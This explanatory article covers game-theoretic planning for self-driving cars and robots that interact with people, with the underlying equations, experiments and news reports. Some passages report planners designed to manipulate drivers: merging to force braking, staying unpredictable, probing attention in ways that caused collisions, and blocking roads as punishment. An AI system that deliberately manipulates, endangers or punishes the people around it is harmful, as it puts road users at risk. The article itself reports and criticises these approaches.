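In the one-variable game with $a = 1$, suppose the ego player starts with the range $[-0.5, 1]$ for $k_2$, and therefore uses the security gain of 3.30, and that $|\tilde w| \le 0.2$. At $x = 1$, the state would change at a rate of $-2.30$ under the ego player's action alone. If the measured rate is $-2.90$, the opponent accounts for $-0.60$, give or take 0.2, so $k_2$ must lie between 0.4 and 0.8.

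With several state variables, each sample adds linear inequalities on the entries of $B_2K_2$. Together, these inequalities define a polytope, a region with flat faces, and each informative sample removes part of it. The polytope is bounded once the recorded states span the state space.

The ego player then solves a robust version of the linear-quadratic regulator, the standard one-player problem of keeping a linear system near zero at the least quadratic cost. It looks for a single gain $K_1$ and a single matrix that together certify that the state decays at every corner of the polytope. The stability condition is linear in the opponent's policy, and every policy inside the polytope is a weighted average of the corners, so if the condition holds at all the corners, it also holds everywhere inside. This makes the search a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard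 software solves reliably. In the one-variable game, the program reduces to the security calculation above, and the new range of $[0.4, 0.8]$ lowers the ego player's gain from 3.30 to 1.77.

The ego player applies the new gain for a short interval, collects more samples, intersects the new constraints with the old ones and solves the program again. Later samples tend to be less informative about the opponent because a good controller drives the state towards zero. At $x = 0.5$, the same disturbance leaves $k_2$ uncertain by 0.4 in either direction instead of 0.2.

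Bianchin and colleagues proved that at every round of this procedure, the chosen gain stabilises the system against every opponent policy still in the set. They also proved that the ego player's policy converges to an $\varepsilon$-Nash strategy, meaning that against the opponent's equilibrium policy, no other linear policy would lower the ego player's cost by more than $\varepsilon$. Convergence requires the state and the disturbance to keep varying enough for the data to remain informative. The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on the disturbance bound, so allowing for larger deviations by the opponent weakens the result. The $\varepsilon$-Nash result covers only the ego player's incentives and assumes that the opponent ends up at its own equilibrium policy.

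They tested the method in a simulation of a person and a robot moving an object together towards a target, as in rehabilitation or assisted lifting. The state consisted of the distance from the target and the speed. The robot sampled every 0.01 seconds and revised its policy every 0.03 seconds. The simulated person used a fixed equilibrium gain plus an oscillation that died away. The robot's two gains settled at 14.10 and 12.52, within 4 per cent of the Nash values of 13.81 and 12.05.

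A second test gave the robot only six data samples, then had it act against the four most extreme opponent policies consistent with those samples. The robust policy stabilised the system against all four. A policy based on the average estimate of the opponent, which stands in for an earlier method by Nortmann and colleagues, failed to stabilise it against one. Keeping the whole set of possible opponent policies is most useful when data is scarce, because with plenty of data the set is small and the average is nearly right.

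Computation limits how many state variables the method can handle. With $n$ state variables, the unknown product $B_2K_2$ has $n^2$ entries, and the method needs the corners of a polytope in $n^2$ dimensions. The crossing has four state variables, so its polytope has 16 dimensions, and even a simple box in 16 dimensions has 65,536 corners. The method also needs measurements of the rate of change of every state variable, which are usually noisier than measurements of the state itself.

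For a strategic opponent, the assumption about deviations is the more serious limit. The method can handle an opponent that is still adapting if its deviations from one fixed policy stay within the assumed bound, but it never discards constraints from old samples. In the one-variable example, suppose the opponent plays a gain of 0.6 until the ego player has concluded that $k_2$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and then stops contributing. The ego player's gain of 1.77 still keeps the state decaying, but its cost is 2.69 instead of the 1.77 it had counted on. The next sample would typically place $k_2$ near zero, outside the established range, so no policy would be consistent with all the data.

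## A self-driving car that plans for another driver to yield

Self-driving cars have traditionally predicted where other vehicles will go and then planned a path that avoids them. This treats other drivers as moving obstacles whose paths do not depend on what the car does. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued that this makes the car defensive and its intentions hard for people to read. In dense traffic, a gap often opens only after a driver notices that someone is moving over, so a car that waits for a gap may wait a long time. In a lane-change example from a poster by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, the car merges behind the human driver if it treats the driver as an obstacle, and ahead if it expects the driver to brake.

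Their planner predicts how the driver will react to each possible plan and chooses the one with the best outcome for the car. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the fullest account.

### Learning the driver's reward

To predict a reaction, the planner needs a model of what the driver wants. It uses rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed, so players maximise them. With $R$ for the car (the robot) and $H$ for the human, the driver's reward at each time step is a weighted sum of features:

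$$r_H(x, u_R, u_H) = w \cdot \phi(x, u_R, u_H).$$

The features, which the researchers chose by hand, cover the distance to the edges of the road, the distance to the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. The closeness feature is a bell-shaped function that extends further along the road than across it.

The weights $w$ come from demonstrations, a technique known as inverse reinforcement learning. One person drove in a simulator among automated cars that followed precomputed routes. The model assumes that this driver was roughly optimal, so that a sequence of controls becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward $R_H$ increases:

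$$P(u_H \mid x_0, w) = \frac{\exp R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)}{\int \exp R_H(x_0, u_R, \tilde u_H)\, d\tilde u_H}.$$

A manoeuvre whose reward is higher by 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. The learning algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. If the driver gave up speed to keep a long gap, for example, the weight on closeness rises relative to that on speed. The integral is hard to compute because it covers everything the driver could have done. The researchers used a method by Levine and Koltun that only requires the demonstrations to be better than similar alternatives.

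### Planning through the driver's response

In the full game, neither player knows the other's reward. Sadigh gives two reasons for not solving it. The computation is prohibitive even with discrete states and actions, and people do not work out equilibria while driving. The planner instead assumes that the driver guesses the car's next few moves and plays a best response to them. It also assumes that the guess is correct. If $u_R$ and $u_H$ are now plans over a short horizon, the two problems are

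$$u_H^*(x_0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H), \qquad u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big).$$

The car's planning problem has the form of a Stackelberg game in which the car leads. However, the car chooses a short open-loop plan instead of a policy, and it is not committed to that plan. It executes the first step, observes what the driver did and solves the problem again from the new state, a procedure called model predictive control. Replanning corrects some prediction errors, but the driver is assumed to respond to a plan that they cannot see and that the car may soon change. Sadigh argues that over a short horizon a driver can extrapolate the car's motion well enough. A later summary, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the method as an approximate solution of the game in leader-follower form.

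The planner improves $u_R$ by following a gradient, which has two parts:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}.$$

The first part is the direct effect of the car's plan on its own reward. The second is the effect through the driver, and it requires the slope of the driver's best response. There is no formula for $u_H^*$ itself, since it is the outcome of another optimisation. But at the driver's optimum a small change in $u_H$ makes no difference to the driver's reward, so $\partial R_H / \partial u_H = 0$. This must remain true when $u_R$ changes. Differentiating the condition with respect to $u_R$ and rearranging gives

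$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}.$$

Suppose $u_R$ measures how sharply the car cuts in, $u_H$ is the driver's acceleration, and the driver's reward is $R_H = -u_H^2 - u_R u_H$. The second derivative of $R_H$ in $u_H$ is $-2$ and the mixed derivative is $-1$, so the driver's best response has slope $-\tfrac12$ in $u_R$. The driver brakes half a unit harder for each extra unit of sharpness.

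The formula describes only small adjustments. If a slightly sharper merge would make the driver accelerate past instead of braking, the slope at the braking response does not show this. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the planner must solve the driver's problem again for every plan it tries. Lin and Tian, whose 2025 survey presents the same pair of equations, list this nesting as the main added complexity. Sadigh says the planner runs close to real time.

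### What the car did and how drivers reacted

Sadigh and colleagues tried the planner in three simulated scenarios. A control version of the car had a reward for avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. An experimental version had an additional reward for affecting the human driver in a particular way.

In the first scenario, the two cars were in neighbouring lanes on a highway, and the self-driving car's extra reward was higher when the driver went slowly. The car merged in front of the driver, who had to brake. In the second, the car started ahead of the driver in the same lane and was rewarded for making the driver move to one side. It straddled two lanes, which left the driver the third. At a junction, where the car was rewarded for making the driver go first, it backed up slightly. This presumably works in the model because the driver's penalty for closeness falls when the car is further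 away, which makes going ahead the driver's best response. Nobody had programmed any of these manoeuvres. The car also merged in front of people when it was rewarded only for reaching its destination quickly.

Ten people, all licensed for at least two years, then drove the human's car in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Their squared speed on the highway was significantly lower when the self-driving car planned to slow them down ($F(1,160) = 228.54$, $p < 0.0001$). In the second scenario they moved left or right as the car had planned ($F(2,227) = 55.58$, $p < 0.0001$). At the junction significantly more of them went first ($\chi^2(1,129) = 106.41$, $p < 0.0001$).

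Real drivers in the study reacted in the direction the model predicted, though they slowed down less neatly than its ideal driver. The study is weaker evidence about drivers in general, because the large test statistics come from many runs by the same ten people, none of whom risked injury by refusing to brake. Sadigh also writes that the driver model would "certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios".

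### How wrong the driver model can be

A later chapter of the thesis measures how much error in the learned reward a plan can tolerate. Let the driver's true reward differ from the learned one by less than $\delta$ for every possible course of events. Sadigh proves that the driver might then choose any $u_H$ that satisfies

$$R_H(x_0, u_R^*, u_H) > \max_{u_H'} R_H(x_0, u_R^*, u_H') - 2\delta .$$

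The factor of 2 appears because the learned reward may be too high by almost $\delta$ for the predicted response and too low by almost $\delta$ for the actual one. The method searches this set for the response that is worst for the car. This is the inner half of a security calculation in which the learned model defines the opponent's possible actions. The car's plan stays fixed, so the search can expose a dangerous plan but does not produce a safer one.

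The plan stopped being safe at $\delta = 0.11$ in a lane change and at 0.025 in a junction crossing. These thresholds are in units of reward, so interpreting them requires knowing how large the error usually is. To estimate this, Sadigh had a person compare 100 pairs of trajectories, checked the answers against the learned reward, and chose a bound of 0.1 from the resulting error distribution. With an error of that size, the lane change was still free of collisions, but the junction crossing was not.

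### Probing a driver to learn their style

The 2016 planner uses one reward for all drivers, although some drivers never brake to let anyone in and others are looking at their phones. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) extended this planner with a hidden driver type $\theta$, either attentive or distracted. Both types had the same learned reward, except that the distracted type had a lower weight on avoiding collisions. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combined this work with the original planner.

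The car holds a belief $b$ over the types, revises it by Bayes' rule and averages its predicted reward over it. It also receives a reward for becoming more certain:

$$r_R^{\text{new}} = r_R + \lambda\,\big[\mathcal H(b_t) - \mathcal H(b_{t+1})\big], \qquad \mathcal H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log b(\theta).$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ measures uncertainty. If the probability of one of two types rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, a gain of 0.19 bits. There is no gain if both types would respond to an action in the same way. The planner therefore favours actions that would make an attentive driver and a distracted one behave differently, and $\lambda$ sets how much driving performance the planner gives up to take those actions.

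In simulation, the car tested whether a driver was attentive by nudging into the driver's lane, braking in front of the driver or inching into a junction. Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove against it, sometimes paying attention to the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Averaged over cars that probed in this way and cars that only watched, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing made the estimate significantly more accurate in both conditions. When the car found that the driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less hard, or stopped and backed out of the junction.

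The 2018 paper added a test in which the car slowed down and moved aside within its lane to find out whether a driver wanted to merge. A driver who did could finish merging sooner, although the car received no reward for helping.

Probing is risky. In some experiments the car came dangerously close to the human's vehicle or hit it, and Sadigh concluded that the ordinary reward for safe driving was not enough. The method also assumes that the driver's type stays the same, but Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that a defensive driver might become more aggressive after being probed. They did not test how people feel about being probed.

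### When both cars lead, or both follow

The planner assumes that the car leads and the other driver follows. If the other vehicle has a similar planner, or a driver who also expects to go first, both may act as leader. In *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020) use the term "conflict" for cases where players who disagree about their roles arrive at different equilibria.

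The researchers simulated a car that must leave its lane because of a parked fire truck while a second car travels alongside. The first car can merge ahead or behind, and the second can yield or continue. Each car planned four seconds ahead and replanned every 0.4 seconds. The researchers varied the starting positions by up to 6.9 metres, or one and a half car lengths. If the cars failed to achieve their aims, they counted the run as taking the maximum time of 10 seconds.

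| Assumed roles | Attempted manoeuvres | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Both treat the first car as leader | Merge ahead, yield | 6.25 s |
| Both treat the second car as leader | Merge behind, continue | 4.87 s |
| Each treats itself as leader | Merge ahead, continue | 9.89 s |
| Each treats the other as leader | Merge behind, yield | 10.0 s |

Two leaders almost always failed to finish safely, and two followers kept making room for each other until time ran out. Both cars replanned with perfect knowledge of each other's position and speed, but this did not resolve the disagreement. Even when the cars agreed on their roles, the first car could hit the second while trying to merge ahead of it if the second had started in front.

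Geary and colleagues propose choosing rewards so that both players prefer the same equilibrium. In a simple version, player $i$ puts a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 on the other's reward and $1 - \alpha_i$ on its own. At the crossing in the first section, a driver with $\alpha_i$ above 0.5 prefers to let the other go, so the two drivers agree only if one weight is above 0.5 and the other is below it. If the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the drivers disagree half the time.

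Their own version, augmented altruism, takes into account that the other player is altruistic too:

$$r_i^* = (1-\alpha_i)\,r_i + \alpha_i\, r_j^* \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_i^* = \frac{(1-\alpha_i)\,r_i + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,r_j}{1 - \alpha_i\alpha_j}.$$

At the crossing, this rules out the case in which both drivers prefer to give way, and the share of disagreements falls from 50 to about 39 per cent. In the remaining disagreements, both drivers want to go first. The method assumes that each player knows both rewards and both weights. In experiments with people, it explained their choices better than earlier game-theoretic models.

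Other planners use a rule to assign the roles of leader and follower. *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, a 2022 paper on a differential-game controller, calculates a number called the TCP for each vehicle and makes the vehicle with the smaller number the leader. Such a rule works only if both vehicles use it and get the same answer, which is least certain when the two numbers are close. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) assigns roles to each pair of vehicles and gives the follower a security policy.

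A human driver's role may also change. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) models the probability that a driver switches role after watching the car. In its simulations, a driver who began as a follower finished second 97.9 per cent of the time. A planner that modelled the switch could persuade a driver to change role, but one that only played the leader-follower game could not. A driver may also learn over repeated encounters to insist on going first, as a simulated driver does in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025).

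### Nash and Stackelberg controllers on model cars

In September 2026, *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* compared the two kinds of controller in simulation and on physical cars at one-tenth scale. The cars drove on straight, crossing paths and controlled only their acceleration. At each step, the controller predicted the result of holding each of a few possible accelerations constant for 1.5 seconds. The cost functions penalized departures from the desired speed, control effort and closeness to the other car.

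These costs form a potential game, so the Nash controller added up both cars' speed and effort costs, counted the shared collision cost once, and chose the pair of accelerations with the lowest total. The Stackelberg controller searched the same list for the leader-follower solution, and the experimenters used a switch to assign each car's role.

The researchers ran each simulated scenario 100 times. On the model cars, the controllers updated their decisions 100 times a second using the cars' own sensors.

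| Controllers and situation | Simulation | Model cars |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal start | Both stay stopped | Both stay stopped |
| Nash, unequal start | One passes first | One passes first |
| Leader and follower, equal start | Leader passes first | Leader passes first |
| Two leaders | One yields | Collision |
| Two followers | Not reported | Both yield |
| Nash or leader, other car holds its speed | Ego car yields | Ego car yields |
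| Nash, other car brakes unexpectedly | Ego car revises its decision | Ego car stays stopped |
| Follower, other car brakes unexpectedly | Ego car yields | Ego car stays stopped |
| Leader, other car brakes unexpectedly | Not reported | Ego car proceeds |

Computing was fast enough with two cars and a short list of actions. The slowest decision on the model cars took 0.76 of the 10 milliseconds available. Stackelberg decisions took about 0.28 milliseconds on average and Nash decisions about 0.04.

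When the cars started level, both waited indefinitely under the Nash controllers. The paper attributes this to the symmetry of the cost functions. The algorithm's tie-breaking may also contribute. It keeps the first of several equally good solutions, so two cars running the same search can each pick the solution in which they themselves wait. A small difference in starting speed or position was enough to determine which car went first.

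In the simulated two-leader run, the centres of the two cars came within 2.3 centimetres of each other. One-tenth-scale cars are tens of centimetres long, so their bodies would have overlapped in a crash. The paper nevertheless describes this case as safe in simulation and attributes the collision between the model cars to sensing and estimation errors. Those errors may still have affected what the model cars did.

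When the other car held its speed and ignored the game, the leader still yielded once the predicted collision cost became high enough. When the other car braked unexpectedly, only the leader used the gap, while the Nash and follower controllers stayed stopped even though the junction was now clear.

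## Drivers who adapt to a self-driving car and exploit it

The Stackelberg planner treats each encounter as though it were the first. If drivers braked when the car cut in yesterday, the planner predicts that they will brake today, because its model of their reward has not changed. But people who meet the same kind of car every day can learn how it behaves. They may stop braking for it, or learn that it always gives way and go when it is the car's turn.

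### How a leader loses its influence

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people meet a simulated self-driving car 36 times: 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, in mixed order. They recruited 63 people online and kept the 45 who showed that they understood the instructions, and they recruited 12 people in person and kept 10. The online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. The in-person participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practised without the self-driving car until they reached expert scores, so that any later change would come from learning about that car, not from learning to drive.

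The car played each encounter as the leader in a Stackelberg game. Its reward rose as the human slowed down and fell by 10 points in a collision. It modeled the human as a driver who wanted to go fast but would lose 100 points in a collision, so it predicted that the human would give way when it cut in.

This worked at first, but by the last encounter significantly more of the online participants passed the car. The table shows how many of the 45 changed their choice between the first and last encounter in each setting.

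| Setting | Yielded first, passed last | Passed first, yielded last |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 21 | 0 |
| Intersection | 20 | 2 |
| Roundabout | 8 | 4 |

These counts follow from the reported test statistics. For a yes-or-no choice, the statistic is $(m-n)/\sqrt{m+n}$, where $m$ people switched one way and $n$ the other, and only one pair of whole numbers fits each reported value. The share of people who yielded therefore fell by 47 percentage points on the highway and 40 at the intersection. The change at the roundabout was not significant. Few people yielded there even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. In all three settings, the ten people with steering wheels got significantly further along the road in their last encounter than in their first.

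Real drivers might adapt more slowly, since they don't meet the same car 36 times in one session. They also have less reason to resist a car that is only merging than one whose only purpose is to slow them down.

Sagheb and colleagues concluded that people had learned to anticipate the car, and they tried three ways of making it less predictable. One adds random noise to the car's controls, within limits meant to prevent collisions. Another rewards the car for following paths unlike its earlier ones. The third rewards it for keeping the driver unsure of its aims:

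$$R_R^{\text{new}} = R_R + \lambda\,\mathcal H(b_{i+1}).$$

Here $b_{i+1}$ is the driver's belief, after encounter $i$, about whether the car aims to avoid a collision, and $\mathcal H$ is the entropy of that belief. This planner earns a reward for increasing the driver's uncertainty about the car, unlike the probing planner in the previous section, which earned one for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver.

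In simulation, this third method slowed all five kinds of driver significantly more than the original planner or added noise did. The researchers then tested it with a drone that repeatedly crossed the path of people carrying blocks across a room. Eleven people encountered each of two versions of the drone 25 times. The Stackelberg drone always backed off when a person came within a fixed distance. The unpredictable drone sometimes backed off earlier and sometimes later, and it spent significantly less time in reverse.

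This is better evidence that unpredictability wins the right of way than that it keeps influence from fading. The Stackelberg drone spent more time reversing in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.09$). The method would also be hard to justify using on public roads, because it works by making people doubt that the machine will avoid them.

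*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* instead has the planner model how people adapt. The driver has a current strategy $z$, such as defensive or aggressive driving, and a second hidden variable $\varphi$ that describes how $z$ responds to the car. Both can change:

$$u_H = \pi_H(x, z), \qquad z_{t+1} = g_s(x, u_R, u_H, z, \varphi), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = g_l(x, u_R, u_H, \varphi).$$

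The car maintains a probability distribution over the hidden variables and chooses actions partly for their effect on later encounters. Cutting in may gain the car a few metres but teach the driver to accelerate the next time, and the planner can weigh that gain against the later loss.

Twenty people drove against this adaptive planner, the plain Stackelberg planner and a Stackelberg planner with added noise. They met each planner 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. By the end, people had found ways around the two Stackelberg planners. The adaptive planner still slowed them on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the intersection. It had fewer collisions than either alternative at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy planner on the highway. Participants also found it the hardest to predict.

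The experiments involved one car and one person at a time. Each additional person adds hidden variables, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. According to the paper, cars that repeatedly merge in front of people may also make them drive more aggressively, which would harm other road users as well.

### Taking the car's turn

A cautious car has the opposite problem, because drivers who know it always waits can take its turn every time, as at the crossing in the first section.

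Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed that the car should retaliate in a limited way. Their idea comes from the folk theorem, a result in game theory that players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. Punishment usually costs the punisher something too. A Stackelberg punishment holds the other player's reward to a cap $c$ and, within that limit, gives the punisher the highest reward it can get:

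$$\max_{\pi_R}\ R_R\big(\pi_R, B_H(\pi_R)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad R_H\big(\pi_R, B_H(\pi_R)\big) \le c,$$

where $B_H(\pi_R)$ is the driver's best response. Without the cap, this is the ordinary Stackelberg problem.

The researchers tested the idea in an online game with a one-lane bridge. A person and a self-driving car approached from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. On each turn a player could move forward, stay or move back. Participants played 20 rounds and received 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to reach the other side.

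The car normally followed the right-of-way rules and backed off the bridge if the person bullied it by driving on out of turn. For 18 participants, it did this in every round. For the other 37, it punished bullying in the next round by driving onto the bridge and blocking it for 18 seconds, which limited the person's payment to 2 cents. If the person then behaved, the car cooperated again. It sounded its horn while a person was bullying it and throughout each punishment.

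The 2 cents was a compromise. A car that maximised only its own payoff would always take the bridge first, whoever had the right of way, and one that minimised the person's payoff would block the bridge indefinitely.

Sixteen of the 18 people who met the purely cautious car bullied it at least once, and all 16 did so again. In the group whose car punished bullying, 31 people bullied it, but only 17 did so again after their first punishment ($p = 0.0016$). Most stopped within a few rounds. The horn may account for part of the effect, because participants did not understand the car's behaviour without it. In the exit survey, however, people mostly attributed their change in behaviour to the delay.

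Punishment would be harder to use on a real road, where a driver may never meet the same car again. In the first section's table, taking the car's turn saves a driver three seconds. If the car has a probability $q$ of meeting that driver again and recognising them, a delay of $D$ seconds deters them only if $qD > 3$. In the experiment, another meeting was almost certain, but if $q$ is 0.01, the delay must exceed 300 seconds, and no city would tolerate a car that blocks a road for five minutes. A fleet could raise $q$ by sharing number plates, but a private company would then hold records of how individuals drive.

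Even a delay of 18 seconds affects everyone behind the punished driver, including any ambulance. The car also can't tell whether a driver who went out of turn was bullying it, failed to notice it, or had brake failure. A driver who feels wrongly punished may respond more dangerously than if the car had been cautious. Cooper and colleagues ruled out threats such as deliberate crashes, but left open how punishment would work alongside a real car's safety features. Their method would also need to be much faster, since it searched a tree of 2.6 million nodes for a game with only 16 arrangements of the two cars.

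Of the participants whom the car could punish, 85 per cent described its driving as fair, which was not significantly different from the 91 per cent who said so of the purely cautious car. They were also more likely to call their own driving fair (73 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of those who faced the cautious car). This suggests that people accept a penalty when they can see what it is for, at least in a game they have agreed to play for a few cents. It is weaker support for letting a company's cars penalise people who have not agreed to take part.

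A milder remedy is for the car to take its turn whenever it can do so safely. This penalizes no one, but it prevents conflict only if other people know that the car will do it.

### A policy that others can read

In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023), Karabag, Smith and colleagues studied a leader whose policy the follower has to infer from experience. In their example, a car with the right of way meets a pedestrian who wants to cross. Each cell lists the car's payoff first, then the pedestrian's, and higher numbers are better.

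| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Car proceeds** | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

The pedestrian's best outcome is to wait and have the car stop. If they step out first, they risk a jaywalking fine, and a car that was going to proceed has to make an emergency stop.

Suppose the car stops with probability $p$. A pedestrian who knows $p$ expects a payoff of $2p$ from waiting and 1 from crossing, so they wait if $p$ is above 0.5. When they wait, the car's expected payoff is $2(1-p)$, and its best policy is to stop just over half the time, for a payoff of almost 1.

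Now suppose the pedestrian has met the car only once and expects it to do the same again. With probability $p$ they saw it stop, so they wait. With probability $1-p$ they saw it proceed, so they step out. The car's expected payoff in this second encounter is

$$p \cdot 2(1-p) - (1-p)\cdot 8(1-p) = (1-p)(10p - 8).$$

| Probability of stopping | Payoff if the pedestrian knows it | Payoff in the second encounter |
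|---|---|---|
| Just over 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best policy for the second encounter is to stop 90 per cent of the time, which makes the car easy to predict but gives up four-fifths of what it could gain from a fully informed pedestrian.

Karabag and colleagues call the difference between the two payoffs the inferability gap. They proved that if the follower's response changes smoothly with their estimate, the gap after $k$ observations is at most a constant times $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. The gap disappears if the car always does the same thing. Otherwise, halving the bound can take four times as many observations. In simulations with a nearly rational pedestrian, stopping 53 per cent of the time was the best policy against someone who knew the policy, but more predictable policies were still ahead after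 100 encounters.

The researchers then had 24 people aged 19 to 31 drive up to a T-junction in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The payoffs, in virtual points, were the same as in the example. Each person met two self-driving cars, 15 times per car. The cars stopped with probabilities ranging from 0.1 to 0.9, and before every encounter participants estimated how likely the car was to stop.

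The car that stopped 60 per cent of the time did worse than those that stopped 75 or 90 per cent. Its average payoff was negative, so a car that always stopped would also have done better. People's estimates settled quickly for the most predictable cars and varied more for the others. Cars that usually proceeded did better than the theory predicted, because many people stopped even when their experience suggested they should go. With 24 people spread over six types of car, each result is based on about eight drivers.

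These results are compatible with those of Sagheb and colleagues, whose machines gained from being hard to predict, because people used accurate knowledge differently in the two settings. Sagheb's drivers used it to get past a car that was trying to slow them down, whereas a pedestrian who correctly expects a car to stop will wait for it, which suits both. Karabag and colleagues proved that a leader can largely avoid the problem if the game is nearly zero-sum or nearly cooperative. In the first case the follower's mistakes mainly hurt the follower, and in the second a single fixed action works almost as well as any mixture. Inferability therefore matters most when the players' interests overlap only in part.

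### When the true model costs more

A leader also has to learn about its followers, and one would expect a more accurate model to lower its cost. *When the Correct Model Fails* gives a counterexample. Two players push a single state variable towards zero over five steps:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.7x_t + 1.4u^L_t + 0.5u^F_t, \qquad x_0 = 7.6 .$$

The leader announces an open-loop plan, the follower responds, and after three steps the leader solves the problem again and announces a new plan. The follower's true cost function puts a weight of 19 on its own effort. A leader with the wrong model sets this weight to 9 and slightly overestimates the follower's weight on the state.

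| Leader's model | Leader's cost before replanning | Cost after replanning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1,443.2 | 50.7 | 1,493.9 |
| Wrong | 1,227.7 | 162.9 | 1,390.6 |

The wrong model lowers the leader's total cost by 7 per cent. The leader underestimates the follower's cost of effort, so it plans to do little itself and even to push the state slightly the wrong way in later steps. The follower expects the leader to carry out this plan and makes an opening effort of 13.4 instead of 7.5. When the leader replans, it drops the later pushes and starts to help, but by then the follower has done most of the work. A leader with the true model would be guaranteed the lowest possible cost if it kept to its first plan, but replanning removes that guarantee.

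The effect can still occur with feedback policies. In a second example with eight steps, the leader's cost was 299.4 with a wrong model and 347.2 with the true one. Because of the wrong model, the leader contributed almost nothing, and the follower made up the difference.

This is not a good reason to use a wrong model on purpose. The researchers also ran 1,000 simulated collision-avoidance games in which the follower tracked the leader, avoided it or ignored it. A wrong model sometimes gave the lowest cost when the follower tracked or avoided the leader, but on average the true model came closest to the minimum cost and the wrong models led to far higher costs. A leader that updated its belief by Bayes' rule also did nearly as well as possible on average.

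In all these games, only the leader's belief changes, while the follower's aims stay the same. A driver who becomes more assertive after several encounters is a harder case, because the true model of the driver also changes. In Sagheb's experiment, the car's model predicted people fairly well in the first encounter but poorly by the twelfth. A Bayesian estimate that pools all past behaviour would be slow to reflect such a change, because the driver's earlier yielding still counts as evidence that they will yield.

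### Robotaxis that stopped hanging back

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has made its cars more assertive. According to Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans*, they used to hang back at junctions and give way at four-way stops, but now push into gaps and accelerate harder from traffic lights. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes cars that start rolling at a crosswalk once a pedestrian has nearly crossed. Most human drivers do the same, although it is technically against the rules.

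The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy traffic because cars that are too passive become disruptive. His account supports the claim that a car can be too cautious for its surroundings, but it doesn't show that people deliberately exploited the cars, as participants did on Cooper's bridge. The reports also don't describe how Waymo's software chooses its actions, so they are not evidence for or against any game-theoretic planner.

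Waymo also says that assertiveness makes its cars more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. This resembles the argument for inferability, since people already know how human drivers behave and can predict a car that behaves the same way. But Karabag's results assume that the leader's policy stays fixed while others learn it. After a software update, people's past observations no longer match how the car drives, and those who had learned that Waymos always wait are the most likely to misjudge the updated cars. One pedestrian told The Wall Street Journal that he was "taken off guard" when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it.

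It is unclear whether the change has made the streets more dangerous. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, argues that the change undermines Waymo's case that its cars are safe. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation of hundreds of incidents, including some in which the cars failed to yield to pedestrians. San Francisco residents reported close calls between the cars and cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Maxwell does not connect the incidents to the more assertive driving, and some of the near-collisions at school crossings date from 2024, before observers noticed the change.

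## Robots and people crossing a shared space

Traffic rules settle many encounters on the road, but no such rules apply when a robot meets a person in a corridor, and neither of them leads. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, so a robot that can compute equilibria must still work out which one the person has in mind.

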